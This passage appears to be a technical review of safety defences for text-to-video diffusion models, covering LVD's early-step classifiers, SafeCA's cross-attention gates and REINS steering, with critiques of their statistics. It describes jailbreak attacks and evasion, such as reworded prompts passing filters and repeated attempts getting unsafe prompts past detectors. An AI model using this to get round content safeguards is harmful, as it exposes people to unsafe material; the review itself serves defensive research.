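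Pang and colleagues also ran the same prompts through AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter2, and labelled those videos themselves, using the participants' labels as a guide. All three models build on Stable Diffusion, which uses a U-Net, although one passage of the paper describes MagicTime as a diffusion transformer.

### From a noisy latent to a vote

At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current latent $z_t$. LVD uses this prediction to estimate the finished latent:

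$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. The formula gives the same kind of preview as $x_t + (1-t)\,u$ in flow matching, but for the older noise schedule. For example, if $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36, a latent value of 1.0 and a predicted noise of 0.5 give a preview of (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0. The formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor is 1.3 in the example but about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, so the first previews are very rough.

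The model's decoder turns the estimate into frames. A classifier built on VideoMAE, a network pretrained on video, then labels the frames safe or unsafe. Despite its name, LVD therefore classifies a decoded preview of the video, not the latent.

Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the five categories at each of the 50 denoising steps, for a total of 250 per generator. They labeled each preview according to its finished video. This works because the sampler adds no new noise during denoising, so each partly denoised video leads to exactly one finished video. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

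LVD then combines the votes from the first $\eta$ steps. If $s_i$ is 1 for an unsafe verdict at step $i$ and 0 for a safe one, it flags the video when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\eta} s_i \ge \lambda\,\eta$$

With five steps, a threshold $\lambda$ of 0.3 requires two unsafe votes, 0.6 requires three, and 1 requires all five. The table shows how the threshold affects the results on MagicTime. The first number in each cell is the percentage of unsafe videos caught, and the second is the percentage of harmless videos allowed through.

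| Steps used | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 68 | 95 / 68 | 95 / 68 |
| 3 | 98 / 34 | 95 / 67 | 91 / 90 |
| 5 | 99 / 40 | 97 / 64 | 87 / 95 |
| 10 | 99 / 40 | 99 / 77 | 84 / 99 |
| 20 | 99 / 74 | 99 / 98 | 81 / 100 |

The first step alone wrongly flags 32% of harmless videos, so when only a few steps are used, it helps to flag a video only if every step judges it unsafe. With 20 steps, this rule becomes a weakness, because a single mistaken "safe" verdict clears an unsafe video.

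If the classifiers at five steps made independent errors, each at the first step's rate of 32%, a unanimous vote would wrongly flag only 0.3% of harmless videos ($0.32^5$). The actual figure is 5%, so the classifiers evidently tend to make the same mistakes. This is expected, since their inputs are successive previews of the same video.

### Accuracy and the tenfold saving

This table gives the accuracy on each model with the best of the three thresholds.

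| Steps used | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The paper's headline accuracies of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.91 come from stopping after 20 of the 50 denoising steps, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2.5. Stopping after 5 steps reduces it tenfold, with accuracies of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.84. Accuracy at the start is lowest for VideoCrafter2 because its first preview is still a jumble. In the 2024 preprint, Pang and colleagues report that the classifiers for single categories reached about 80% accuracy on that model at the first step and about 95% soon after the second.

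These figures are somewhat optimistic because Pang and colleagues picked the best threshold using the test videos. Half of those videos were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. At the headline setting, LVD blocks 2% of harmless videos on MagicTime, 12% on AnimateDiff and 13% on VideoCrafter2. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, even the MagicTime detector would block about two harmless videos for every unsafe one.

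Pang and colleagues compared LVD with Unsafe Diffusion, an image-safety method that checks only the finished result, using the same VideoMAE classifier for both. On MagicTime, Unsafe Diffusion caught 98% of unsafe videos but let through only 56% of harmless ones, for an accuracy of 0.77. They credit LVD's advantage to the extra information from the intermediate steps, though a finished video should be easier to judge than a rough preview. The advantage more likely comes from LVD combining many votes and having an adjustable threshold, while the output checker gives a single verdict that leans heavily towards "unsafe". Raising the output checker's cut-off would make the comparison fairer.

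The tenfold reduction is in denoising steps alone, but LVD also has to decode a preview at every step it uses. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one decoding on CogVideoX-5B takes about 4 seconds, roughly as long as a denoising step. At that speed, running and checking five steps takes about as long as ten denoising steps, so the reduction in time is only about fivefold.

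Harmless videos also need these extra decodings, and they still run to the end. If LVD catches 87% of unsafe videos after five steps and each decoding costs one step, it saves computation overall only when more than about 13% of prompts are unsafe:

$$0.87 \times 45 \times p > 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.13$$

Kwon and colleagues trained a tiny network that converts a latent into rough frames in about 20 milliseconds, and scoring those frames takes about 20 more. If these faster previews are good enough for safety checks, the break-even share of unsafe prompts falls to about 0.1%.

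### Adversarial prompts and starting images

LVD does not use the prompt, so wording that gets past a text filter should not help an attacker if the video still looks unsafe. Pang and colleagues tested this with SneakyPrompt, an attack on image generators that searches for wording that gets past a safety filter. They used 74 to 156 prompts from each of its four search methods and kept only the unsafe videos.

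After 20 steps, LVD caught 91% to 99% of these videos, depending on the model and the search method. After 5 steps, it caught 81% to 92%. The attack started from 200 unsafe prompts. With their original wording, the 20-step rates were 97% on MagicTime, 96% on AnimateDiff and 91% on VideoCrafter2, so evasive wording made little difference. The final paper corrects the preprint's figure for accuracy on adversarial prompts from nearly 1.0 to above 0.90.

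However, SneakyPrompt was used to find prompts that bypass a different filter. The paper doesn't test LVD against an attacker who keeps submitting prompts until one gets through, which would be a harder test.

Pang and colleagues also generated 180 videos from unsafe images with each of AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter2, and reused the classifiers they had trained on text-to-video output. With 20 steps and a threshold of 0.6, LVD caught 97% on VideoCrafter2 and 87% on AnimateDiff, so the paper's summary figure of above 0.90 does not hold for AnimateDiff at this setting. When they required a unanimous vote, the rate on AnimateDiff fell to 21%, compared with 74% for videos made from text.

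Some of the AnimateDiff classifiers evidently fail when the input changes from text to an image. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 brings the detection rate back to 98%, but on text-to-video output that setting blocks 41% of harmless videos. The test included no harmless videos made from images, so the false-alarm rate for image inputs is unknown.

### What a recognisable preview means

LVD's results show that unsafe content is often recognisable after a tenth of the denoising steps, but not that the model settles the content at that point. With a sampler that adds no new noise, the prompt and the starting noise determine the entire video before the first step. The result then becomes easier for a classifier to recognise as denoising proceeds.

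Determining when content becomes hard to change requires an intervention, such as switching the prompt partway through denoising. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion images largely kept the characteristics set in the early steps after a later prompt change. Early content therefore seems persistent as well as recognisable, at least in images.

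A preview also can't show which layer or word introduced the unsafe content, because every layer and every word of the prompt may have contributed to it. Tracing the source requires measurements inside the network, such as *SafeCA*'s comparison of cross-attention across blocks and steps.

### Later tests on diffusion transformers

LVD's classifiers can't simply be reused on Wan or CogVideoX. Each was trained on previews from a particular step of a particular model, so a different noise schedule or number of steps would probably require retraining. *FlowGuard* (2026), which covers early detection in image generators, identifies heavy early noise and differences between latent spaces as obstacles to transferring a detector between models. Some newer video models also need only four denoising steps, so stopping after the first reduces denoising computation by at most a factor of four.

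The basic finding is more likely to carry over. Kwon and colleagues used previews from CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1-1.3B to predict how well the finished video would match its prompt. Their detector reached a decision after an average of 11 of 50 steps for the first model and 10 for the second. They measured quality, not safety, but a preview that shows whether the requested objects are present may well also show nudity or a weapon.

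Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, found that a flat boundary separates safe from unsafe generations in transformer hidden states at early steps, but they did not find one in the latents. The latent result doesn't contradict LVD, because LVD's classifiers work on decoded frames and are much more flexible than a flat boundary.

Classifiers can also work on latents without decoding them. Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, trained a small network that classifies CogVideoX-5B latents in about 5 milliseconds per clip. Of the clips it flagged, 98.6% were adult content, and it found 96.0% of all the adult clips. But it works only after the last denoising step, so blocking a clip saves only the compute needed to decode it.

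Their data also make the task easier than it sounds. The adult clips came from adult websites and the others from YouTube, so the classifier may have learned differences in filming style. All 11,039 clips came from 160 videos, and the test clips probably came from about 16 of them. Khatri and Prabhu did not test adversarial prompts.

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough safety test on a transformer in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. They studied Self-Forcing, a four-step model derived from Wan2.1-1.3B that releases a video in chunks of about three quarters of a second. A linear classifier separated harmful from harmless chunks with an AUC of 0.860 using hidden states and 0.748 using the finished latent. Hidden states from blocks 6, 10 and 14 of 30 gave almost the same result.

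Their system uses a small network on the hidden states to decide which chunks a slower video-language model should check. Without a defence, an unsafe prompt produced an average of 46.3 harmful frames out of 81.

| Defence | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 0 |
| Hidden states alone | 6.6 | 0 |
| Video-language model on random chunks | 37.2 | 4.8 |
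| Video-language model on chunks chosen from hidden states | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Video-language model on every chunk | 0.9 | 80.1 |

The hidden states are clearly useful for deciding where to check for unsafe content, but they are less reliable on their own. Stopping generation based only on their signal interrupted 4.4% of harmless videos, compared with 0.4% for the combined system.

Cao and colleagues also tested 154 unsafe prompts that a language model had reworded until they passed a text filter. The combined system reduced harmful frames from 14.9 to 2.6 per video. This supports LVD's finding that evasive wording does not necessarily hide unsafe content inside the model. The system was less effective when the prompt changed partway through the video, reducing harmful frames only from 10.9 to 6.6. An attacker allowed four attempts per prompt got 34% of unsafe prompts past the system, so this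 kind of detector is vulnerable to repeated attempts.

This system stops a video early in playback, but it uses hidden states from the last denoising step of each chunk, so it doesn't test how soon unsafe content becomes recognisable during denoising, which LVD measured. A direct test would be to save previews and hidden states at each step of an ordinary 50-step Wan or CogVideoX run and train safety classifiers on each step.

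Cao and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful content instead of stopping the video. They took the average difference between harmful and harmless activations and subtracted it from the hidden states while the model regenerated a flagged chunk. The detector's score fell from 9.26 to −5.21, well into the range for harmless content, but most of the harmful content remained, with the average number of harmful frames falling only from 46.3 to 40.7.

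## SafeCA: how jailbreak prompts change cross-attention across layers

*SafeCA*, published in August 2026 by several of the researchers who built T2VShield, looks for the source of unsafe content in the network's cross-attention. It reports that jailbreak and harmless prompts produce increasingly different cross-attention as denoising goes on, and describes a defence that weakens unusual attention during generation.

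### The measurement

SafeCA recorded cross-attention features for 128 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench and SafeWatch, and for 128 clean prompts, which ask for harmless videos. It recorded them in 28 transformer blocks at 20 denoising steps. For each of the 560 combinations of block and step, it divided the distance between the two groups by the variance within them. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart and the prompts within each group have similar features.

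The ratio was generally higher for jailbreak prompts than for clean ones, and the difference grew steadily over the denoising steps, which SafeCA calls a "cumulative separation effect". At the last step, the difference was largest in the deep blocks. SafeCA also reports that the two groups become more linearly separable, or easier to divide with a flat boundary, because the distance between them increases while the variance shrinks.

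This measurement probably used an early version of Open-Sora. The sampling steps are numbered up to 99, and Zheng and colleagues report that Open-Sora 1.2 cut the number of steps from 100 to 30.

The features are probably the same ones that the defence uses, which average the output of a cross-attention layer over all $N$ video tokens:

$$z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j A_{ij}V_j=\sum_j \bar A_j V_j$$

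Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from video token $i$ to word $j$, $V_j$ is the word's value vector, and $\bar A_j$ is the average attention to the word. Each feature is therefore a weighted average of the words' value vectors.

### How much the ratio shows

*SafeCA* gives no formula for the ratio, and what it measures depends on the formula. Suppose it is the distance between two groups' averages divided by the variance. A distance of 1 and a variance of 0.25 give a ratio of 4. If a later block doubles every value, the distance becomes 2 and the variance 1, so the ratio falls to 2 even though the groups overlap as much as before. Dividing the squared distance by the variance would avoid this. Without some correction for scale, a difference in the ratio between blocks may only reflect the size of their activations.

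It is also unclear why jailbreak and clean prompts have different ratios, since the distance between the two groups is the same for both. If each ratio uses the variance of its own group, a higher ratio for jailbreak prompts means only that their features vary less, perhaps because the prompts cover a narrower range of subjects.

The word "cumulative" is ambiguous too. If it means the separation summed over all steps so far, the total had to rise, because every step adds a positive amount.

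A linear classifier would test linear separability more directly, but the paper doesn't report one. The classifier would need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it. The measurement used only 256 prompts, and activations in these models typically have over a thousand dimensions. With more dimensions than prompts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the prompts used to fit it, even if they were assigned to the groups at random.

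The difference between any two groups of prompts with different subjects probably grows somewhat over the steps, because attention maps normally sharpen during denoising, as in the basketball experiment on Wan. Comparing two harmless groups, such as prompts about cooking and prompts about football, would show how much of the growth is ordinary.

In Open-Sora 1.x, a word's value vector in a given block stays the same at every step, so any growth in the separation between the two groups within a block must come from changes in attention. However, different words have different value vectors, so the groups could already be separated at the first step even if the model distributed its attention the same way for both.

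### Unsafe subjects or adversarial wording

The team attributes the separation to jailbreaking, but the two groups probably also differ in subject. Of the prompts that Miao and colleagues collected for T2VSafetyBench, only 19% in the preprint and about 15% in the published version came from attack methods. *Two Frames Matter* (2026), a paper about another video jailbreak, calls the mixture of plain and attack prompts unsuitable for directly comparing attacks, and uses only unique natural-language prompts.

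SafeWatch has a similar problem. T2VShield acknowledges that the dataset isn't tailored to jailbreak attacks, so most of the 128 "jailbreak" prompts may be openly unsafe requests.

SafeCA states that its clean prompts have the same distribution of meanings as the jailbreak prompts, but reports no check of this. The match can't be complete, because the jailbreak prompts ask for violence and nudity, which clean prompts can't include. The groups may also differ in length and style. A longer prompt divides the same total attention among more words, which could change the features even without an attack.

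Separating these explanations requires a third group of prompts that are openly unsafe. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared openly unsafe, harmless, and disguised prompts in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The disguised prompts describe something harmless that looks the same as the forbidden content.

Huang and colleagues measured how similar a prompt's hidden state was, at each layer and step, to that of a reference prompt naming the unsafe concept. Disguised prompts initially scored like harmless ones, but their scores moved towards those of openly unsafe prompts in the middle steps. They also trained a sparse classifier, which picks out the few combinations of layer and step that best distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The classifier relied heavily on early layers for openly unsafe prompts and mostly on deep cross-attention layers for disguised ones.

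The attention head that mattered most for violence responded similarly strongly to disguised prompts, openly unsafe prompts and adversarial prompts from an automated search, but only weakly to harmless prompts. This head evidently responds to violent content however the prompt is worded. Cross-attention can therefore differ between jailbreak and clean prompts even if adversarial wording produces no distinctive pattern.

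The separation in *SafeCA* grows late and is strongest in deep blocks, which looks more like the pattern for disguised prompts, even though most of its prompts were probably not disguised. Open-Sora may process openly unsafe prompts differently than Stable Diffusion does, or the growth may come from the normal sharpening of attention. A test on video could use three versions of each request: a plain unsafe one, a disguised one that produces the same footage, and a harmless one with the same people and setting. If the plain and disguised versions stayed close together while both moved away from the harmless one, the separation would reflect the content.

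### Why deep blocks may not be special everywhere

Which blocks differ most may also depend on the subject of the prompts. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that knowledge in PixArt-α, the image generator Open-Sora started from, is spread over many blocks, although some are consistently dominant. Across the models in that study, copyright-related knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks, while knowledge of animals was more widely distributed. Two groups of prompts about different subjects could therefore differ most in particular blocks even if neither group contained adversarial wording.

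Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, found a different pattern in FLUX.1, an image transformer with 57 blocks. For one sexual prompt, the heads that gave the most attention to the word for nudity were mostly in blocks 6 to 27. Switching off attention to that word in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity, but switching it off in the least sensitive 99% did not.

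This demonstration uses a single prompt, but it tests causation, whereas SafeCA's ratio measures only a difference. A large separation in a deep block may originate in earlier blocks, which change the video tokens and therefore which words their queries attend to.

### Self-attention and feed-forward layers

SafeCA assumes that self-attention mainly keeps frames consistent, that feed-forward layers mainly combine local features, and that neither has much influence on how a jailbreak takes effect. It doesn't measure either type of layer.

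The earlier studies of U-Nets give some support for prioritizing cross-attention, and *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) mentions similar patterns in a transformer. But the transplant experiment on Wan suggests that self-attention maps can also carry a lot of content.

The assumption about feed-forward layers looks weaker. *ConceptPrune* (2024) describes a method that removes selected neurons from these layers in an image model. Pruning reduced the number of test prompts that produced nudity from 796 to 47, out of 4,703. When Huang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the rate of nude images from 45% to 3% for openly unsafe prompts and from 98% to 11% for disguised ones. Image quality fell only slightly.

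These results show that some feed-forward neurons are needed to generate nudity, but not that those neurons respond to adversarial wording. Video transformers may also work differently. Measuring the same ratio after the self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers of each block would show where the separation increases most.

### Choosing where to intervene

The defence compares a new prompt's attention with statistics from clean prompts. For each selected block and step, it stores the mean and variance of the clean features, their main directions of variation, and a threshold. The threshold is a high quantile, such as 85%, of the clean prompts' deviations from the mean.

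The team applies the defence during the first 60 denoising steps in the 16 cross-attention blocks with the largest differences, giving up to 960 combinations of block and step. The separation is greatest at the end of denoising, but the team intervenes earlier because they expect unsafe content to be harder to reverse once it has built up. During these earlier steps, the differences are most prominent in the middle blocks and some deep ones.

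The paper's introduction says this selection uses features from clean prompts, but choosing the blocks where jailbreak prompts differ most from clean ones also requires jailbreak prompts. The prompts for the original measurement came from the same two collections as the test prompts, and the paper doesn't say whether the two sets overlap. Any overlap could make the defence look somewhat better than it would on new attacks.

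### Three gates acting on one word

In each selected cross-attention layer, SafeCA multiplies a word's key and value by a factor $G$ between 0.001 and 1. This factor is the product of three gates called attention masking, energy normalisation and a semantic adapter.

Attention masking weakens words that receive unusually high attention. If $a$ is the attention to a word, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the clean mean and standard deviation, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the gate is

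$$G_{\text{mask}}=\exp\left(-0.7\,\max\left(0,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}-\tau\right)\right)$$

Energy normalisation limits attention to a narrow band around the clean mean, from $\mu-0.2\sigma$ to $\mu+0.2\sigma$. Its factor is the limited attention divided by the original attention. The semantic adapter measures how far the whole attention pattern is from the clean prompts, a distance $d$, and applies a small reduction:

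$$G_{\text{adapter}}=1-0.05\,s(d-\tau)$$

If $s$ is the usual sigmoid function, which ranges from 0 to 1, the adapter shrinks a key or value by at most 5%. This formula can't change the direction of the vectors, although the team describes the adapter as redirecting abnormal meaning.

For example, suppose a word's attention has a clean mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean. An attention of 0.25 is then three standard deviations above the mean and two above the threshold.

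| Gate | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | exp(−0.7 × 2) = exp(−1.4) | 0.25 |
| Energy normalisation | 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Semantic adapter, if the pattern is beyond the threshold | between 0.95 and 0.975 | about 0.96 |
| Product of all three | 0.25 × 0.44 × 0.96 | about 0.10 |

SafeCA would therefore shrink this word's key and value to about a tenth of their original length.

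These settings also affect harmless prompts. With a threshold at the 85% quantile, about 15% of clean deviations are high enough to trigger attention masking. Energy normalisation affects many more, since 42% of clean values lie above $\mu+0.2\sigma$ if attention is normally distributed. A word only one standard deviation above the mean, with an attention of 0.15 in this example, is multiplied by 0.11/0.15, or 0.73.

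The paper defines the clean mean and variance only for the averaged output vector $z$, but the gates need a mean and variance for the attention to each word. If SafeCA calculates these by position in the prompt, it would compare the fifth word of a new prompt with the fifth words of the clean prompts, regardless of their meaning.

### Why shrinking a key can backfire

A word's attention score is the product of its key and a video token's query, so shrinking the key moves the score towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. In the example below, SafeCA shrinks a word's key and value to a tenth of their length, and two other words have scores of 0.

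| Original score | Word's attention weight | Its weight after also scaling the value | Weight of each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% → 38% | 3.8% | 11% → 31% |
| −2 | 6% → 29% | 2.9% | 47% → 35% |

The word's attention weight rises when its score is negative, but scaling the value still reduces the word's total contribution from about 6% to 2.9%. Each of the other words also loses about a quarter of its weight, although the defence was not meant to weaken them.

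This can happen even for a word with unusually high average attention. For example, "dog" may have high scores at video tokens that show the dog and negative scores in the background. SafeCA applies the same factor at every video token, so it could weaken attention to "dog" where the dog appears and disturb attention to other words in the background.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their defence for image transformers by subtracting from the score. Subtracting 1, for example, changes a score of 2 to 1 and a score of −2 to −3, so the attention to that word falls whether the score is positive or negative.

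### Results against attacks and other defences

The tests of SafeCA used 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench and prompts from four attack methods. One is T2V-OptJail, and the other three, AutoDAN, DACA and SneakyPrompt, came from work on chatbots and image generators. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) without and with SafeCA, as measured by an automatic judge and by people.

| Prompts | Automatic ASR | Human ASR |
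|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 54.29% → 23.93% | 47.78% → 21.06% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57.14% → 18.33% | 50.28% → 16.13% |
| AutoDAN | 61.07% → 20.46% | 53.74% → 18.99% |
| DACA | 25.56% → 9.51% | 22.49% → 8.37% |
| T2V-OptJail | 59.29% → 24.33% | 52.17% → 21.41% |

SafeCA cut the automatically measured rate of unsafe videos by 56% to 68% for every set of prompts. On T2VSafetyBench, the number of unsafe videos fell from 152 to 67 out of 280. Without SafeCA, the strongest attack, AutoDAN, raised the rate by only about seven percentage points over the benchmark prompts, so most of the successful attacks in the table came from requests that already worked without further optimisation.

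The comparison for the other attacks is less certain. The undefended rates for SneakyPrompt, AutoDAN and T2V-OptJail correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 280, but their defended rates do not. The team may have used different numbers of prompts with and without the defence, or averaged several judgements.

The paper also compares SafeCA with T2VShield, a simple keyword filter, and two defences that work on the prompt's vectors, SAFREE and VideoEraser. The first column below gives the main comparison on T2VSafetyBench. The paper doesn't name the model used for this comparison.

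| Defence | Main comparison, automatic ASR | Open-Sora, automatic / human | CogVideo, automatic / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29% | 52.32% / 51.31% | 62.14% / 60.41% |
| Keyword filter | 45.36% | 50.12% / 48.31% | 49.29% / 53.62% |
| VideoEraser | 43.25% | 41.56% / 37.86% | 31.14% / 29.11% |
| SAFREE | 39.64% | 38.15% / 34.51% | 36.51% / 32.16% |
| T2VShield | 29.73% | 29.53% / 32.51% | 34.29% / 39.17% |
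| SafeCA | 23.93% | 23.41% / 25.79% | 27.56% / 33.41% |

The abstract's claim that SafeCA reduces jailbreak success by about 20% is a comparison with T2VShield. In the main comparison, the success rate is 5.8 percentage points lower with SafeCA than with T2VShield, a relative reduction of 19.5%. The reduction compared with an undefended model is much larger.

SafeCA's advantage over T2VShield is also uncertain. The 29.73% rate given for T2VShield almost exactly matches the rate that Liang and colleagues reported without the final video check. With the check, they reported 22.4%, which is lower than SafeCA's 23.93%. However, the SafeCA team lists a 17.1-second delay for T2VShield, which matches the full system. Rerunning both defences on the same prompts, with and without the video check, would settle the question.

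On CogVideo, the automatic judge rated SafeCA the best defence, but human raters put it behind both VideoEraser and SAFREE. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

For CogVideo, the SafeCA paper cites the report on CogVideoX, which uses joint attention rather than separate cross-attention layers. The gates could still act on the text tokens' keys and values, but shrinking a text key would then also shift attention weight to video tokens. The paper describes no adaptation for this design, so it is hard to know exactly what the CogVideo test measured.

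On SafeWatch, SafeCA reduced the rate from 28.33% to 13.33% without new reference statistics. The rate with T2VShield was 14.96%, a difference of only about five videos across 300 prompts.

### Harmless videos change too

The team generated videos from 100 harmless prompts in the style of WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned stock footage, and compared them with the original model's videos. Semantic distance measures how much the visual content has changed, and frame difference (temporal LPIPS) measures how different neighbouring frames look. The table also shows the time each defence adds per video.

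| Defence | Structural similarity (SSIM) | Semantic distance | Frame difference | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.0605 | – |
| Keyword filter | 1 | 0 | 0.0632 | 0.02 s |
| VideoEraser | 0.1110 | 0.0377 | 0.2342 | 672.7 s |
| SAFREE | 0.1877 | 0.0379 | 0.1949 | 545.1 s |
| T2VShield | 0.3766 | 0.0222 | 0.0612 | 17.1 s |
| SafeCA | 0.3449 | 0.0316 | 0.0585 | 0.1 s |

An SSIM of 0.34 means that SafeCA changes videos considerably even when the prompts are harmless. The small semantic distance suggests that the videos still show roughly the same things, perhaps in different positions. Ratings of how well the videos match their prompts would be a better test of quality.

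T2VShield changed the videos slightly less than SafeCA did, as measured by both SSIM and semantic distance, even though T2VShield may rewrite the prompt. SafeCA's clearest advantage over T2VShield is speed.

SafeCA's frame difference is 0.0020 lower than the original model's 0.0605, but this is only weak evidence of smoother video. The keyword filter's SSIM of 1 means that it left the videos unchanged, so its frame difference should also be 0.0605. It is 0.0027 higher, a larger discrepancy than SafeCA's apparent improvement. A lower frame difference could also mean less movement.

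The stock-footage captions are an easy test because they are probably similar to the clean prompts used to compute the reference statistics. SafeCA reacts to unusual attention patterns, which don't always come from unsafe prompts. A prompt for a surgery documentary or an abstract animation might also produce attention outside the clean range. Huang and colleagues included harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when they tested an image defence, and SafeCA would need a similar test on video.

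### What the ablations support

The team added the gates one at a time and repeated the tests.

| Active gates | ASR on T2VSafetyBench | SSIM | Semantic distance | Frame difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29% | 1 | 0 | 0.0605 |
| Attention masking | 34.72% | 0.3312 | 0.0179 | 0.0668 |
| Masking and energy normalisation | 27.81% | 0.3375 | 0.0224 | 0.0629 |
| All three | 23.93% | 0.3449 | 0.0316 | 0.0585 |

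Attention masking accounts for about two thirds of the fall in ASR and nearly all of the drop in SSIM. The other two gates make the model safer with little effect on SSIM. Adding the semantic adapter slightly improves SSIM and frame difference but raises the semantic distance from 0.0224 to 0.0316. The paper mistakenly describes this rise as a reduction and credits the adapter with restoring the quality of harmless videos.

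Applying the defence for more steps lowered the ASR until about step 60, after which it levelled off. Around 16 blocks worked best, and about 64 clean prompts were enough for the reference statistics. These experiments support the chosen settings, but the paper doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for choosing them.

The team concludes that cross-attention is the critical pathway for jailbreaks. The ablations only partly support this, because a defence can lower the ASR by damaging the model. Huang and colleagues showed this by applying their own intervention to random attention heads. At most 1% of the resulting images contained nudity, but the images had collapsed. Their FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose to 260, compared with 69 when the intervention targeted the selected heads.

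Two comparisons would help test SafeCA's explanation. One would mask attention in 16 randomly chosen cross-attention blocks, and the other would make a change of similar strength to self-attention or the feed-forward layers. The explanation would be much stronger if changing the selected cross-attention blocks gave the largest safety gain for the same loss of quality.

### Closed models and attackers who adapt

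SafeCA needs access to a model's keys and values, so an outside developer can't apply the gates to a commercial service. For such services, the paper proposes tracing unusual attention back to particular words, then removing or rewriting those words before sending the prompt. The attention would presumably have to be measured in an open model. The paper shows one example on Sora, where a revised beach prompt produced a less sexualised video. One example is too little evidence to estimate how often the method works.

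The paper also doesn't describe an attack designed to bypass SafeCA. Someone with the model and the reference statistics could search for prompts that keep attention within the clean range. Huang and colleagues tried a similar attack on their image defence. Their search made the prompts trigger the selected heads less, but almost none of the resulting images were unsafe, perhaps because the prompts had also drifted far from their original meaning. SafeCA uses a different signal, so it would need its own test.

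### Harm that develops over time

The SafeCA paper notes that the method may miss prompts whose unsafe meaning is complex or develops over a long stretch of video. In the benchmark, attacks involving pornography and violence succeeded most often. Attacks in the temporal risk category succeeded less often on average, but some still succeeded.

One reason for this weakness may be that $z$ averages attention over every video token, and therefore over every frame. If a word receives strong attention only in the first half of one video and only in the second half of another, the two averages can be identical. A separate average for each latent frame could show whether attention to a word rises or falls during the clip. The defence would then need reference statistics for each frame, and clean prompts with enough variety in their timing that ordinary scene changes don't look suspicious.

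## REINS: where in the network unsafe content can be redirected

SafeCA weakens unusual attention in 16 blocks of a network. REINS, which Kundu and colleagues published in June 2026, instead adds one fixed vector to the hidden states of a single block, a technique called steering. It aims to make the model generate a harmless scene related to the one in the prompt, without retraining or filters. To choose the block, Kundu and colleagues measured how much each layer's hidden states differ between safe and unsafe videos, and tested steering at different layers. The difference was largest in the deepest layers, but steering worked best near the middle.

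### From labelled videos to one direction

REINS needs separate calibration for each model. Kundu and colleagues generate 500 videos from prompts likely to produce unsafe content and record the model's hidden states during generation. A classifier then uses eight frames from each video to label it safe or unsafe. They train one version of the classifier on SafeSora and another on SafeWatch-Bench. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the whole procedure, including the final evaluation, takes less than 24 hours on one graphics processor.

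For each layer, REINS averages the hidden states over all video tokens and then over the first half of the denoising steps. In Wan2.1-1.3B, this leaves 1,536 numbers per layer for each video. The averages no longer show where or when anything appears in the clip.

Supervised PCA then looks for a direction in these vectors. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, while the supervised version, as *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) explains, finds the directions that depend most strongly on a set of labels. Let $R$ hold one row of averaged hidden states per video, and let $Y$ have one column marking the safe videos and one marking the unsafe ones. $H$ is a matrix that subtracts the average from each column. Supervised PCA finds the vector $u$ of length 1 that maximises

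$$u^{\top}A\,u, \qquad A = R^{\top}H\,YY^{\top}H\,R$$

The solution is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue. Kundu and colleagues use this eigenvector as the layer's safety direction and the sum of the largest eigenvalues as the layer's score.

### Two labels give a difference of averages

According to the paper's appendix, $A$ has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. With two labels, it has only one. Every video is either safe or unsafe, so the two columns of $Y$ add up to 1 in every row. After centring, one column is therefore the negative of the other. Multiplying them by $R^{\top}$ gives $c$ and $-c$, where

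$$c=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}}(r_i-\bar r)=\frac{n_s n_u}{N}\,(\mu_s-\mu_u)$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector for video $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over all $N$ videos, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the averages of the $n_s$ safe and $n_u$ unsafe videos. It follows that $A = 2cc^{\top}$, a matrix of rank one. Its eigenvector points from the unsafe average to the safe average, and its eigenvalue is

$$2\left(\frac{n_s n_u}{N}\right)^{2}\lVert\mu_s-\mu_u\rVert^2$$

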